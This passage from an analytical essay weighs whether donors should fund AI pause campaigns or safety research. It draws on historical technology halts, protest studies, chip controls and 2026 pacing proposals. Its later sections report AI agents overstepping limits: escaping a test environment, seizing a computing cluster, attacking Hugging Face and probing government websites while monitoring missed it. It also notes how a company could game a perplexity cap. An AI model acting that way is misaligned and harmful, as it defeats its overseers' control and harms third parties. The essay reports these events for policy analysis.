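This is useful evidence against assuming a full catch-up, but it isn't conclusive for AI. Heninger doesn't count how many of the graphs contain a pause caused by an outside event, so "no good examples" could mean either that technologies rarely catch up after such pauses or that such pauses are rare. A reader of the AI Impacts blog also notes that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. AI may depend more on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.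 That is why a 12-month pause in Gan's simulation delays the end of the dangerous period by only 5.2 months.

The hypothetical campaign for a six-month delay cost $17 million per basis point. That price rises to $33 million if developers make up half the lost time, and falls to about $8 million if the pause drives away investors and the delay grows to a year. The seven-month pause in recombinant DNA led to a delay of up to three years, so the longer delay is realistic, at least for a field with little commercial money.

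### The price of stopping something forever

If the completion conjecture is right, a temporary halt only postpones a dangerous technology, and preventing it forever would require permanent enforcement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers how much enforcement that could take.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are gray. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it unless it takes extraordinary precautions. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15 percent of humanity or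 a comparable economic collapse, so it includes disasters that fall short of extinction.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current. Suppose a million people could build such a weapon, and each had a one in 10 million chance per year of trying to destroy civilization with it. The hazard rate would be 0.1 a year, or nearly a 10 percent annual chance of disaster. If the police stopped 99 percent of attempts, the chance of disaster over a century would still be 9.5 percent. Reducing it to 0.1 percent would require stopping 99.99 percent of attempts.

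Bostrom thinks that stopping nearly everyone could require constant surveillance of the whole population. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied that governments would still enforce the law selectively and might use the system to punish legitimate behavior. The economist Robin Hanson worries that strong global government would give the world a single point of failure. If a surveillance system had a 1 percent chance of leading to a permanent worldwide dictatorship, it would add 100 basis points of existential risk. That might be acceptable in a world where nuclear bombs were easy to make, but not to prevent a technology that posed a total risk of 50 basis points.

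Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't recommend halting technology in general. Where a good defense is possible, a temporary halt combined with targeted work would avoid most of this burden. Delaying mirror bacteria until scientists could detect and kill them would require people who mostly don't want to build them to hold off for some decades, which is a far smaller undertaking than watching every laboratory forever.

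### Which cases people remember

These cases are a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed, because they aren't a random sample. Researchers on AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for technologies that people had resisted by brainstorming, asking others and reading related work, then chose promising examples. This is a sensible way to learn how halts happen, but it leaves out most of the campaigns that failed. A longer list from AI Impacts adds genetically modified crops and fracking, which some countries resisted while others went ahead.

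If the six technologies described here were the only successes from 60 serious campaigns, the success rate would be 10 percent, and with 600 campaigns it would be 1 percent. Some of the six were at most partial successes, since American nuclear plants kept running and the first gain-of-function pause ended after three years.

Bias in the record can also make technology look harder to stop than it is. People who think technology is unstoppable point to technologies that exist. If scientists quietly dropped a dangerous idea before anyone else had heard of it, historians wouldn't know to count it.

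A fairer test would list every technology that scientists or activists tried to stop in a given decade, then follow them all. Without such a test, the historical record is still good evidence that halts are possible, especially for technologies with few developers and little profit. But it isn't precise enough to show whether a particular campaign has a 1 in 40 or a 1 in 400 chance of success. In some of the earlier calculations, that difference determines whether a donor would do more per dollar by funding the campaign or a research grant.

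## What attempts to slow AI have achieved so far

People have campaigned to slow AI since 2023, so there is now some direct evidence of what their spending has achieved, and some evidence of what safety research has achieved in the same years.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company that July. Within a year, Google and Anthropic had released models about as capable as GPT-4.

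The letter produced no measurable delay. It may have made the idea of a pause more respectable, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown by 2026. But by then they had seen their own systems misbehave, which may have been enough to persuade them.

A few failed campaigns are weak evidence about the odds of success. If 20 campaigns each had a 1 in 40 chance of success, all 20 would fail about 60 percent of the time. If each had a 1 in 400 chance, all 20 would fail about 95 percent of the time, so 20 failures would favor the lower figure only slightly.

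### What PauseAI has done with $600,000

PauseAI, which wants a binding international treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, has spent less than $600,000 since it began in 2023. With that money it has set up groups in more than 15 countries, held a conference at the European Parliament and helped organize a London protest of about 300 people, which it calls the largest AI safety protest so far. The figure excludes a great deal of unpaid work, including two years of full-time work by the current chief executive, so the total cost to society is higher than the cost to donors. It also excludes PauseAI US, a separate organization.

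None of these activities has delayed AI. The nearest thing to a concrete result came in Britain, where 60 politicians signed a PauseAI letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Google had not given the British government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro for testing. The letter may have helped, though Google could have had other reasons.

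PauseAI would need only a small chance of causing a delay to match a research grant. By the square-root rule, a $600,000 campaign for a one-year delay breaks even at about a 1 in 670 chance of success if the safety field spends $0.2 billion a year, or 1 in 2,000 if it spends $0.6 billion. PauseAI's record so far neither proves nor rules out an effect of that size.

Campaigning is also still a very small field. Kairos, which develops talent for AI safety, recently raised $50 million for two years, about 125 times what PauseAI spends in an average year. Other campaign groups are larger than PauseAI, but the contrast supports Dickens's view that donors neglect advocacy.

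### Whether protests work

In *Do protests work?*, Dickens reviews the best studies of how protests affect elections and public opinion. Most studies can't show whether protests win support or merely happen where support already exists, so Dickens focuses on natural experiments, most of which use the weather. Unexpected rain keeps people at home, so researchers can compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry.

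One study found that rain during the 2009 Tea Party protests in the United States lowered the Republican share of the vote at a later election by about one percentage point. It estimated 12.6 extra votes per protester, while a study of the 2017 Women's March found about three. Rain on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, predicted higher rates of birth defects a decade later, presumably because places with smaller demonstrations did less about pollution, whereas rain on other days that spring did not predict these rates.

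Dickens excluded a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests because rain in most of the periods tested as a check also seemed to predict the vote. Violent protests in the 1960s appear to have reduced support for the protesters. When Dickens pools violent and peaceful protests, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

Dickens is 90 percent confident that protests work in some settings, and discloses a past donation to PauseAI US. The main difficulty is applying this result to AI, because the protests studied were nationwide and concerned subjects most voters already knew about. Even at the Tea Party's rate of votes per protester, 300 protesters would win fewer than 4,000 votes, and it would take several more steps to turn those votes into a delay.

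Protests might also help other groups. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes polls taken just before and after disruptive British climate protests in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. If AI protests worked the same way, part of PauseAI's benefit would be giving more influence to policy groups that never protest. But the fund pays for climate protest, and a before-and-after poll can't rule out other causes.

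A review of 50 recent studies, reported in a Grist article that Vote Earth Now reposted, found that climate protests tend to move public opinion toward the cause without an apparent backlash. The number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems because, as a critic points out in the discussion of *Protest movements*, 1,000 studies of something useless would produce about 50 positive results by chance.

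### What actually slowed AI in 2026

The clearest delays came in 2026, and none was a direct response to a pause campaign. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access 19 days later, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Withdrawing a finished model can reduce state risk while the model is out of use, but it doesn't by itself slow work on the next one. PauseAI's leaders also argue that if an administration acts overnight without public support, another can undo its action just as fast.

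OpenAI stopped development twice, first in July after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources toward safety. That matters because, in Gan's simulation, an early pause is worth more than four times as much if the freed computing power goes to safety research rather than to customers.

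OpenAI announced the second stop in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, reports Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Training resumed about four weeks later, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, and internal use of the models.

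During that stop OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz) notes that OpenAI had planned the release for October and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers therefore waited a few weeks longer for a new model.

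| Event | What it delayed | For how long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Nothing measurable | None | A campaign |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Use of finished models | 19 days | Government order |
| OpenAI's first stop, July 2026 | Development at one company | Unclear | Attack by its own agents |
| OpenAI's second stop, September 2026 | Development at one company | About four weeks | Agents exceeding instructions |
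| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | A release | A few weeks until its successor | OpenAI's safety standards |

Only the two stops at OpenAI delayed development, and its competitors could continue theirs. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves 27 percent of what a common rule would. If the same share applied to a short stop, OpenAI's four weeks would achieve about as much as a one-week pause by all the leading companies.

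Campaigners might deserve a little credit. Condon notes that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing companies to slow down, and a company may find it easier to stop when many people already think it should. But the incidents are enough of an explanation on their own, so a donor who credited these weeks to campaign spending would overestimate what the money achieved.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the largest deliberate attempt to slow anyone's AI development, though it aims to hold back a rival rather than the most advanced companies.

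American controls on chip exports seem to have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips rather than a lack of money. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to one that OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. The size of the American lead doesn't show how much the controls contributed to it, because American companies also had more capital and an earlier start.

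A larger lead reduces existential risk mainly if the leader uses it to improve safety. If chip controls account for three months of a six-month lead, they have given American companies up to three months in which they could pause without falling behind, but that time does little for safety if nobody pauses. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China, according to Condon. A campaign for chip controls therefore does more for safety if a campaign for a pause also succeeds.

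### Employees, Congress and the elections

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies called on the American government to help build tools to control the pace of automated AI development internationally. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts over 1,300 signatories, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives 1,134. Like the biologists who called for a pause in 1974, the signatories were warning about their own work. But they asked only for the ability to slow down later, and their employers have far more money at stake than the biologists had.

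The signatories claimed that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. IFP, a think tank, finds empirical support for the first claim, although it is unclear how much automation would speed up progress. The other two depend more on qualitative argument. IFP still considers the danger serious enough to prepare for, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on data centers.

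In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It hasn't become law. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

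Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, though AI seems to have decided few races. According to the article, strong legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature.

The elections make a donor-funded campaign more likely to succeed, but perhaps not soon enough. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If they are right, a law that has to wait for the next president would come after the period when, according to most models, delay would be valuable.

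### Three proposals for going slower

PauseAI's treaty would ban training of the most capable systems worldwide, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. Of the current proposals, it would cause the longest delay and is the hardest to win. PauseAI thinks it needs several major powers to be willing at once, a technical plan ready to use, and probably an alarming event that overcomes political inertia. One of its Australian organizers initially put the chance of a treaty at about 15 percent and has raised that estimate after recent events, but it remains well below half. Any one donation could raise the chance of a treaty by only a small fraction of that estimate.

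IFP wants governments to prepare a conditional rule for pacing AI, without slowing anything yet. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, officials would give it incentives to move people and computing power into safety research, defenses for society, or products for customers. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

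The think tank lists 23 preparatory measures, chosen partly because they would be useful even if the danger proves small. Several would make a later agreement easier to enforce, such as building a data center so that outsiders can verify what it does. Another would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, or $840 million over a decade. Removing one basis point of risk is worth $65 billion to the American government, so the center would have to remove only about 0.013 basis points to justify $840 million.

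Most of these measures need Congress or a federal agency, but IFP also suggests that philanthropists fund prizes for verification technology. Better verification would make a treaty more likely to hold and might make governments more willing to sign one, though the prizes would not delay AI by themselves.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the third proposal on November 30. Constantin reports that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they are not proposing a halt. They have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

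They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises this as a real sacrifice because competitors can now see where OpenAI stands.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training and misses what models learn afterward through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored roughly the same on text prediction but 127 and 149 on a scale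 of overall capability. A limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much this gap matters. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A year-long cap would then delay AI by at most about six months, with an uncertainty range of three to eight months.

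A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also save up better training methods during the cap and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because a weak standard, once in place, can be built on. They would add a limit on improvements to training methods.

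### Whether pause campaigns backfire

Some critics fear that stronger players could take over the political force that pause campaigners create, as American railroads may have done with the commission Congress set up to regulate them. AI companies might, for example, get their own "safety research" exempted from a treaty that shuts out everyone else. PauseAI replies that it can reduce this danger with a specific demand and carefully drafted policy. Another reply is that even a captured treaty would leave fewer companies racing. That helps only if the remaining companies slow down, and in Gan's model they would have less competitive pressure to speed up.

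A related worry is that a movement against dangerous AI will turn into one against AI in general. One PauseAI organizer estimates that about half of new members care much less about extinction than about other grievances. A sympathetic participant in the London protest complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned existential risk. Public anger could block data centers or image generators, which would do great social harm and remove little existential risk. PauseAI's supporters answer that a public movement is coming whatever they do, and that it is better if some of its members care about catastrophe. This seems right, but it supports influencing the movement, which may not require making it bigger.

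PauseAI's international organization has no presence in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced systems. One potential donor guesses that persuading American politicians does about three times as much for a treaty as persuading Australian ones. PauseAI's volunteers reply that smaller countries can suggest terms that neither great power could propose without looking weak.

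Campaigners can also alienate people whose help they need. Some AI policy workers say harsh personal criticism from PauseAI US makes cooperation difficult, though its defenders think people who build dangerous systems ought to face moral criticism. PauseAI US supports technical safety research only cautiously, because some of it might make AI more capable. If that attitude drew researchers away from the field, delay would be less beneficial, because most of its benefit comes from the research people do in the extra time.

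Even a small backlash could cancel the expected benefit of a campaign that will probably fail, but the studies of peaceful protest give some reason to think backlash is uncommon.

### What safety research has yielded

The evidence on research is also mixed. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside an AI model, and for years their most ambitious goal was to explain completely how a model works. On December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from that goal to work that can improve safety within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that a complete explanation has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

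Research has been useful, though less so than its most ambitious supporters hoped. The change of plan also shows how short timelines affect the value of a grant, since research that needs ten years is worth little if dangerous systems arrive in two. A long delay would make such projects worthwhile again, but a donor who expects no delay should favor work that produces results quickly.

Companies still can't reliably control their most advanced models. IFP describes how OpenAI's agents worked together in July to escape a test environment and take over one of the company's computing clusters. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed in late September that agents had misused government websites over the summer, so either its monitoring missed this behavior or the company was slow to act on it.

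Research may become much more productive as AI does more of it. In one project that IFP cites, Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent about the same time, five to seven days, on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for the researchers. If results like this carry over to harder problems, a donor could buy far more safety research per dollar. But the same ability would speed up the work that makes AI more dangerous, and companies will probably spend more on that.

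None of these results has a price per basis point, and the companies themselves, rather than donors, paid for many of them. Philanthropists could more readily fund outside evaluators. One of these, the nonprofit Transluce, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI made its own disclosures at around the same time, so it is impossible to say how much Transluce's finding contributed to the September stop. But testing and investigation are more likely than protest to have caused some of 2026's delays. For example, OpenAI's safety staff kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers by showing that it fell short.
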